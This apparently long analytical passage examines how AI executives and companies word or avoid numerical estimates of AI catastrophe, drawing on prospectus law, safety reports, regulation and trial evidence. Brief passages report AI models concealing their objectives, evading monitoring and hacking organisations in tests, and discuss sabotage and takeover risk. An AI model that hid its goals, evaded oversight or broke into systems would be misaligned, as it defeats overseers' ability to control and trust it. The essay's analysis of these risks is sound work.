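SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI, sold shares to the public earlier in 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, compares the length of the two companies' risk sections. SpaceX's takes up 38 of more than 250 pages, at most about 15% of its prospectus, and Anthropic's takes up 93 of 335, or 28%. Musk and Amodei have given fairly similar spoken estimates of P(doom), so those can't account for the difference.

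But page counts are a crude measure, because many of Anthropic's pages cover matters such as chip supply, opposition to data centres and dependence on a few large customers, and Mowshowitz found a lot of repetition. Anthropic also may not have chosen all of the wording itself. It submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and amended it five times before October, and National Law Review notes that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, may ask a company to expand its discussion of risks during such a review. The draft that journalists saw in September already contained the phrase "existential risks to humanity", according to L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The risk section of that draft took up 80 of 261 pages.

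OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare, so readers can't yet see how its lawyers would word the risk Altman calls "very low". It filed confidentially in June 2026, but Altman has signalled that it won't go ahead with a listing for now.

### What American securities law rewards

A few weeks before the filing, the Semafor column *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's and OpenAI's lawyers would word a risk factor about ending civilisation. Several rules affect the wording, and most favour a long warning without a number.

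Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size, so even a tiny chance of disaster can be material. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering price, so a 0.1% chance of the shares becoming worthless is an expected loss of $1.5 billion. But Item 105 only requires a company to explain how each risk affects it or its shares, so the company can say that a disaster "could" happen without giving a probability.

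**Liability for misleading statements.** Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted a material fact that it needed to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company has no such defence. Buyers can recover no more than the offering price, so the theoretical maximum in Anthropic's case is $81.3 billion. A company can face heavy liability under Section 11 for understatement and omission, but rarely for warning too much, because a buyer would struggle to show that an excessively gloomy prospectus caused a loss.

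A probability of catastrophe is an opinion, and the leading case on opinions in registration statements is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued it over some of them. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion it states, or if it omits facts about the basis for the opinion and so misleads a reasonable investor. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

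Suppose Anthropic had written, "We believe the chance of an AI catastrophe is below 1%." Amodei must sign the registration statement, and investors' lawyers would ask how he could have believed this after telling Axios 25%. They would also ask why the company had left out Hubinger's estimate. Anthropic could reply that the three figures concern different events, so the vagueness of Amodei's spoken answer might help him in court.

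A figure of 25% would be much harder to attack as an understatement. But investors could still question its basis under *Omnicare*, and there is no validated method for producing such a figure. By reporting that people inside the company have concerns, Anthropic discloses the disagreement without having to defend any one person's estimate. The law doesn't forbid stating a probability, but adding one gives a company little protection.

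In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that gives companies some protection from private lawsuits when their forecasts turn out to be wrong. A company is generally protected if it identified a statement as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus don't qualify. Courts still apply their own doctrine that specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid forecasts in a first prospectus and to include detailed warnings. This probably matters more for a sales forecast than for P(doom), because a single outcome can prove a sales forecast wrong but can't disprove a probability of 10%.

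A warning can mislead if it describes a past event as a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had told them that its risk factors had not materially changed, although Google had found a software bug that exposed users' private data. In 2023 the same court revived claims against Facebook. Facebook had warned that outsiders could misuse its data, and investors alleged that it already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case and then dismissed it without a ruling. Both were fraud suits over periodic reports, but investors can make the same argument about a prospectus under Section 11.

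This may explain some of Anthropic's frankest passages. The company wrote that its safeguards "have been" circumvented, and that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people make dangerous weapons. It had also disclosed that its models hacked three organisations during tests, so saying only that models "could" break into other people's systems would have been legally dangerous. In the November amendment, Rijo found a new warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. The rule penalises companies for understating the past and present, which people can check, but doesn't make them say how likely a future disaster is.

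The prospectus is therefore weaker evidence of alarm than it may look. The State of AI argued before the filing that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that this would change once officers and directors had to sign a legal document. But signing gives a company more reason to mention the risk, because leaving it out becomes expensive and the warning protects the company in court. A company that privately put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would have good reason to include much the same sentence as one that put it at 25%.

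The warnings didn't deter many buyers either. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The company sold the shares for $83, and they ended their first day at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Investors had known about the existential-risk warning since September, so we can't tell from the price what they would have paid without it. They might have reacted differently to a stated probability of catastrophe, such as "25%", which is a reason for a company to avoid giving one.

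### Labels in safety reports

AI companies also publish safety reports, often called system cards or risk reports, on their models. Anthropic described the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) as "very low" in July 2026 and as "low" in September. The change shows that the company had become more worried, but not by how much.

Anthropic had used similar language in an October 2025 pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4. It judged the risk of sabotage by the model to be "very low, but not completely negligible". It defined the risk reasonably clearly, as a misaligned model acting on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, but gave no percentage for "very low". To support this judgment, Anthropic argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and lacked the ability to carry out complicated sabotage without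 being caught.

An argument like this is more useful than a label alone because readers can see what would undermine it. A company should raise its risk label if testers find a model hiding its goals, if models get better at evading monitoring, or if the company lets them do more work without supervision. By October 2026 Anthropic was telling investors about developments of all three kinds. Nolan reports that its models were writing a large and growing share of its code and doing more of its research, including safety research, while getting better at concealing their objectives. If a company's tests become less reliable, its estimate should arguably become both higher and less certain, and a single word such as "low" can't convey both changes.

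In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The level describes a model's abilities rather than the odds of a catastrophe, and is defined in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for classifying dangerous abilities. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The framework calls for safeguards at this level even while a model is in development.

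As a probability, "cannot rule out" is as vague as "not zero", but here the phrase has consequences. It puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe, and OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Further testing could also settle the question, and on 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical. That classification describes what the model can do, not how likely anyone is to use it for an attack that kills thousands of people.

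### Rules that ask for estimates

Regulators have begun to require companies to assess catastrophic risk, but not yet to quantify it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, and signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from risks such as loss of control and cyberattacks. They must also state in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable.

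The code allows estimates in numbers or words, so a company could comply without ever stating a percentage. Its examples include a percentage range paired with an amount of damage in euros, a plain "moderate", and "unlikely" paired with "high" impact. The code does encourage numbers for timing, since signatories should estimate when they expect a model to reach the next tier of risk and can give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

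California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same threshold Casper adopted. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risk from models they use internally, but the law doesn't require them to include a probability in any of these documents.

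SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which arguably covers what a chief executive says in an interview on the company's behalf. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Calling the risk "very low" would be hard to challenge under this test, because the state would first have to establish what the phrase meant. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion.

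Stuart Russell proposes that governments set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe and require developers to show, before they release a system, that it stays below the limit. He has suggested a limit of around one in 100 million per year for extinction. If Amodei's 10%, the bottom of his 2023 range, referred to extinction over ten years, it would be about 1% a year, roughly a million times Russell's limit.

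Russell's model is nuclear power, where operators have to calculate how often a reactor core can be expected to suffer damage. They can do this because engineers know how often pumps and valves fail and how one failure leads to another. Nobody has equivalent data for AI, so a company facing Russell's limit today might produce an impressive calculation based on guesses. Russell could accept this objection and still defend the limit, because his proposal would bar developers from releasing a system if they can't calculate its risk. Under that rule, Morgan Dwyer's "I don't know" to the New York City Council would have been a reason to refuse OpenAI permission.

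## Telling strategic vagueness from honest uncertainty

Morgan Dwyer may have been telling the truth when she told the New York City Council "I don't know". There is no past case of an AI destroying a civilisation to base an estimate on. A listener who treats every refusal to give a figure as evasion will misjudge people who really don't have one.

### The reasons executives give

Executives who refuse to give a number tend to offer similar reasons. Hassabis told Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no P(doom) because a figure would imply a precision that does not exist. Royle reports that Ibrahim said she would not guess because she is an engineer. Altman said he did not know how anyone could make the estimate.

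Hinton, who has no company to protect, shares these doubts, and so does Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs. LeCun thinks the danger is small but, according to Scribner, says any estimate would be a wild guess. He added that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" but gave no probability for either.

### When the evidence supports no single number

Some philosophers think that a reasonable person can lack a precise probability. From the 1970s onwards, Isaac Levi argued that evidence is often too weak to support a single number, and that a person should then hold a set of probabilities and suspend judgment between them. He distinguished this from having a definite probability and reporting it loosely. An executive who says "somewhere between 2% and 20%" could be doing either.

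The philosopher James Joyce defends imprecise probabilities with the example of a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Someone who insists on precision might consider every possible bias equally likely. Every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, is then equally likely too. The chance of fewer than 17 heads is therefore 17/101, or 16.8%, slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that knowing nothing about a coin can justify such an exact opinion.

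The statistician Peter Walley explained imprecise probabilities in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI agents black out an American city by 2030. Someone might buy the ticket for $3 or less, sell one for $20 or more, and do neither at prices in between. Their probability of a blackout then runs from 3% to 20%. They can turn down a bet at $10 without being evasive, because their opinion isn't precise enough for them to pick a side.

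This defence supports stating a range, as Amodei and Leike did, better than it supports saying "not zero". "Not zero" fully describes someone's uncertainty only if their range covers nearly everything from 0% to 100%, and someone with a range that wide can hardly learn from experience. For example, suppose AI agents break into another company's systems, and an observer thinks this is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a range of 1% to 20% becomes about 2% to 33%, but a range of 0.0001% to 99.9999% barely changes.

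The defence fits Altman's July answer worst. He can consistently reject exact figures and still believe the odds are "very low", but that phrase sets a rough upper limit on the probability, and he needs some reason for it. If nobody can make any estimate at all, as he suggested in September, he can't know that the odds are very low.

Levi's approach also shows how people can make decisions without settling on one number. If a risk is unacceptable at 1%, 10% and 20%, nobody needs to choose between the figures before acting. Dwyer reasoned this way in answering the council, and it is a good argument for refusing to train a dangerous model. But to justify training one, OpenAI has to believe that its safeguards bring the risk below 1%, and that belief is itself an estimate.

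### Too unreliable for policy

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known argument against basing policy on P(doom), in an essay for their newsletter, Normal Tech. They considered three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there are no past AI extinctions and no events similar enough to use instead. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers partly do when they use physics to estimate the odds of an asteroid strike, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, but nobody can build up a track record on an event that happens at most once.

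Shendruk quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches "more credible than yours or ours". The two don't conclude that the risk is low. They want governments to prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, including a negligible one.

Their argument is a weaker excuse for executives than it may seem. A government can often find measures that make sense at any level of risk, such as better defences against cyberattacks. An executive deciding whether to train a more powerful model may not have that option, because training it could be reasonable if the risk is 0.1% and indefensible if it is 20%. Executives who go ahead are relying on at least a rough view of the odds, and the public can fairly ask what it is.

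### The charge against precise numbers

Shendruk thinks the people who give numbers are the ones who mislead. She calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Forecasters can base the chance of rain on physics and centuries of records, but a figure like 10% for extinction only looks like that kind of forecast. Listeners trust it because of the speaker's reputation rather than any method.

Shendruk also points to how widely the estimates vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants, and in nearly every group, estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75%. The highest group median was 4.75%. She argues that a median of baseless numbers is also baseless. She also cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers. The report on that survey includes a warning that these experts did not seem to be accurate forecasters.

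Even a sincere number can mislead if speakers and listeners understand it differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, a P(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. The public hears something more like an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a 10% chance that its next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

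A number may also distract people from more useful questions. Harford wonders whether exchanging P(doom) estimates is a way to avoid serious conversations about regulating AI. He retells the strategist Kees van der Heijden's story about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Its planners hadn't thought about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't have helped them. Similarly, a regulator can't learn from an estimate of "10%" whether to worry more about engineered viruses or about AI systems that escape human control.

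Critics also suspect the motives of those who give high figures. Shendruk thinks it's a safe bet that somebody benefits when AI insiders talk about extinction, because this distracts from present harms such as scams. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports a related suspicion that the biggest companies stress the dangers to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors.

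Shendruk is right that a percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. But her objection also applies to Altman's "very low", since listeners can judge that only by his reputation too. A speaker can reduce the problem by giving a rough range and calling it a guess, as Hinton does.

If listeners treat a stated probability as marketing and a refusal to give one as evasion, they will be suspicious whatever an executive says. To learn anything about motives, they need tests that an honest executive could pass.

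### Are executives vague only about catastrophe?

One test is to compare a speaker's answers on different subjects. A speaker who is honestly uncertain should be vague wherever the evidence is poor, while one who is strategically vague should be vague wherever giving a number would hurt their interests.

| | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A figure would help the speaker | Both would give a figure | Strategic speaker gives a figure, honest one is vague |
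| A figure would hurt the speaker | Strategic speaker is vague, honest one gives a figure | Both would be vague |

For most executives, catastrophe is both hard to predict and awkward to discuss, so either strategic vagueness or honest uncertainty could explain a refusal to give a P(doom). Asking about something equally hard to predict but pleasant, such as a future in which AI makes everyone rich, is more revealing. Ibrahim declined to predict that too, although an optimistic forecast would presumably have been good for Google DeepMind.

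Altman does less well. Royle reports him as saying that within ten years, college graduates will be doing exciting and very well-paid jobs in space. He gave a deadline even though nobody has good evidence about the job market in space. But he didn't give a probability, so this only partly contrasts with his answers on extinction.

Hassabis refused to give Fridman a P(doom), but in the same interview he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%. He could reasonably argue that forecasts of AGI can draw on years of measured progress in AI, while nobody has measurements of catastrophe. But AGI is also unprecedented and hard to define, so a probability for it might be just as falsely precise.

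Amodei gives numbers for bad outcomes as well as good ones. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He has not given a time frame for catastrophe. He may find the timing of unemployment easier to predict, or he may avoid putting a date on catastrophe because doing so would be much more awkward for his company.

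Musk puts numbers on nearly all his forecasts. He has given a P(doom) of 10% to 20% and a date for the end of money, and in April 2026 he testified that AI could be smarter than any human by the following year, according to the Associated Press' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He is precise across topics rather than selectively, though this doesn't make his forecasts accurate.

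### Do answers change with the audience?

An honest speaker's answer should depend on the question and the evidence, while a strategic speaker's may also depend on who is listening. The two are hard to tell apart over long periods. Altman stopped predicting the end of the world as OpenAI became more valuable, but he also watched AI develop over those years and may have changed his mind.

Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which he accused them of betraying the company's charitable mission, offers a better comparison. Musk's lawyers hired Stuart Russell as an expert witness, and OpenAI asked the judge to exclude his testimony. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, OpenAI called his views "speculative" and "alarmist" in its filing. Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk.

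The word "speculative" is consistent with Altman's view that nobody can estimate the risk, but "alarmist" is harder to reconcile with a statement that ranks extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Lawyers write such filings to win a case, so this one may not reflect what Altman believes, but it shows that OpenAI was willing to play down the danger when that suited it.

Musk had the opposite incentive in court, because his case was stronger if jurors thought OpenAI's original mission was vital to humanity. SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know* (2026) reports that he kept bringing up doomsday, including a "Terminator" scenario, until Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told him the jury had got the point.

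Anthropic's answers have become less numerical in more formal settings. Amodei gave 25% to a news outlet, but Logan Graham gave no figure under oath to the New York City Council, and the company's prospectus has none. This fits strategic vagueness, but Graham may not share Amodei's estimate, and a company has good legal reasons to keep one person's guess out of a prospectus.

A coming share sale can't fully explain why Altman declined to estimate the risk in his interview with Shontell. He said in the same interview that OpenAI would not go public until 2027. If he had kept quiet only to protect an imminent offering, the delay should have made him more willing to name a figure. But he still had existing investors, customers and regulators to think about.

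### Private messages in Musk's lawsuit

If executives are being strategically vague, we would expect them to be more definite in private than in public. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many private messages between the company's founders. The judge adopted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

The exhibits released by 30 April 2026 include percentages for who would win the AI race but apparently none for catastrophe, judging by Field's descriptions in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In December 2018 Musk told Altman that without drastic changes, OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%". In a 2016 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that DeepMind's chance of building a "deep mind" might not pass 50% within two or three years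 but would probably pass 10%. He added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so even his private figures may have leaned towards the answer he found useful.

Musk described the danger itself in words rather than numbers. In November 2015 he wrote to Altman that AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat". In February 2023, after Altman complained about Musk's public attacks on OpenAI, Musk replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake", according to Fortune (2026). These messages match his public warnings, so he doesn't seem to have been much calmer in private.

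The founders' circle also used vague phrases in private. In early 2018 Musk wrote that even with Tesla's help, the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small, but "it just isn't zero". Shivon Zilis, his chief of staff, told him that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. They were trying to persuade colleagues but had no public to reassure. Executives who use the same phrases on podcasts may just be talking as they normally do.

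Altman's 2015 emails don't contain a hidden estimate either. That May, he told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not" possible, so someone other than Google should do it first. He wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". His views in the emails are compatible with his public remark a few weeks later that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

In June 2015 Altman suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the new laboratory was under way, and then releasing it with a message saying that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. This is evidence that he planned his statements for effect, but not that he misrepresented his beliefs.

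OpenAI's private and public statements about how open it would be show a clearer gap. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever told his co-founders that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup". Two months later, a WIRED fact checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Co-founder Greg Brockman drafted a reply saying this was the best approach in the short term but "might not be" later, because some technology could be dangerous.

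Musk approved the reply, which used "might" where Sutskever had written "will" and did not mention recruitment. This looks like strategic vagueness, though Brockman may simply have been less certain than Sutskever. The exchange was about OpenAI's publishing plans, which the founders controlled, so it doesn't show that they held equally definite views on extinction.

The founders also chose a precise number for effect. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce far more than $100 million in funding "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He proposed $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he eventually gave about $38 million. Musk may have meant the promise when he made it, but he chose the figure partly for how it would sound, and critics suspect that executives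 choose their P(doom) figures the same way.

The trial could not produce a P(doom) because the judge had ruled that Russell could not give the jury his opinion on the likelihood of extinction, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, argued that she had banned only numbers and Russell could still describe the risk in words. The judge then barred Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe at all. When Molo complained that this was ironic for a company that claimed to care about safety, she replied that it was also ironic that Musk was developing the same technology.

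In the testimony Bloomberg reports, Altman spoke about control of OpenAI and his own honesty, and gave no estimate of the risk. Former board members testified that they had removed him in 2023 partly over his honesty and candour. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said, "I believe so." The board's complaint might make a listener slower to accept his reasons for refusing a figure, but it concerned his dealings with directors, not his estimates of risk.

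There is less evidence about other executives' private views. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. This gave him a motive to dismiss the danger in public, but he would have had the same motive if he sincerely considered the fear hysterical.

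### What insiders say

Employees and former employees know much of what executives know, and some risk less by naming a figure. If they consistently give much higher probabilities than executives do, the executives may be playing down the danger. If they are just as vague, the executives' vagueness is more likely due to a lack of evidence.

| Insider | Position at the time | Probability | Event | Deadline |
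|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | Head of a research nonprofit, formerly at OpenAI | About 50% | Doom, broadly defined | Shortly after human-level AI |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Alignment lead at Anthropic | More than 10% | All humans dead | Ten years |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Had just left Anthropic | "Could" | Everyone dead | End of the decade |
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | Joining OpenAI's board | "I expect" | Permanent loss of control, if alignment does not improve | None |
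| Alex Turner, September 2026 | Formerly at Google DeepMind | About one in three | AI takeover | None |
| Alex Turner, October 2026 | Formerly at Google DeepMind | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years |

Hubinger had a lot to lose, since he still worked at Anthropic and posted weeks before an offering that could value the company at $2 trillion, according to Axios. Some people saw his post as a public relations blunder and others as deliberate fear marketing. He also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which a company would be unlikely to advertise to investors.

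Hubinger's figure is compatible with Amodei's 25%, since both put the chance of something terrible at 10% or more. But Hubinger meant extinction within ten years, while Amodei meant a broader set of disasters with no deadline. If they agree about the danger, Amodei's figure should be higher than Hubinger's, and it may well be. Hubinger's post gives no reason to think that Amodei is hiding a much greater fear.

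Coxon was freer to speak but still gave no number. In his resignation post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Like the phrases executives use, "could" gives only a lower bound. He was trying to raise the alarm, so he had no obvious reason to be vague about the odds to reassure anyone. A missing number is therefore weak evidence that a speaker wants to play down the risk.

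Turner gave about the same probability for two different events. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that in a Guardian essay in September he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, without giving a deadline in that passage. At a summit in India in October, he gave one in three for AI killing humanity within ten years. A takeover need not kill everyone and might take longer than ten years, so he should have given the second event a lower probability unless he had become more worried. He called the estimate intuitive, which may explain why he used the same figure for both.

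Christiano moved in the other direction, from numbers to words. In 2023 he put the overall chance of doom at about 50% shortly after the arrival of human-level AI, close to the 46% in his published breakdown. On the day he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, Axios quoted him as expecting people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. He wrote that most people "could die" if that happened. A new director has reasons to avoid a startling percentage, but "I expect" suggests a probability above 50%, so his wording was not reassuring. His estimate may not have changed, because the 2026 statement assumes alignment has not become more robust and the 2023 figure was an overall chance.

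Insiders who speak out are not a random sample of their colleagues. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 put the risk above 10%. If 10% of the worried researchers and 1% of the others speak out, the public will hear from ten worried people and nine calm ones. The company will look evenly divided even though the calm researchers outnumber the worried ones nine to one. Selection can also hide concern if worried employees stay silent to protect their jobs or the value of their shares.

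Insiders have mixed motives too. Turner left Google DeepMind over a Pentagon deal that, he wrote, lacked restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and he now campaigns for slower development. Both facts give him reasons to stress the danger, though neither makes his estimate insincere. Likewise, an executive may honestly have no figure and also be relieved not to have one.

### Verdicts on individual executives

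Honest uncertainty explains Ibrahim's vagueness better than strategy does. The reason she gave fits her answer, and she applied it to a pleasant forecast as well as a frightening one. But this judgment rests on a single interview, and a figure from her on an equally uncertain subject could easily overturn it.

Altman has probably been strategically vague at least some of the time. He called the odds "very low" and later said he didn't see how anyone could estimate them. His company's lawyers called a fellow signatory's warnings alarmist. He has also said which figures he would find unacceptable, which gives him a clear reason not to give an estimate. But no published message shows that he has a private P(doom), so he may be managing the impression he gives without hiding a number.

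Amodei has repeatedly said that the risk is substantial, so he isn't concealing that belief. The evidence doesn't show why he leaves out the deadline, or why he refused to repeat his range in November 2024. Musk is not vague about the size of the risk, and his private messages suggest that his worry is sincere, though he stresses it most when it helps him.

Hassabis's case is undecided because his figure for AGI is evidence against his stated reason but doesn't refute it. There is too little private evidence to judge Zuckerberg, Huang, Nadella or Pichai. Dwyer and Graham were speaking for their employers, so their answers to the council are better evidence of what OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to say than of what they personally believe.
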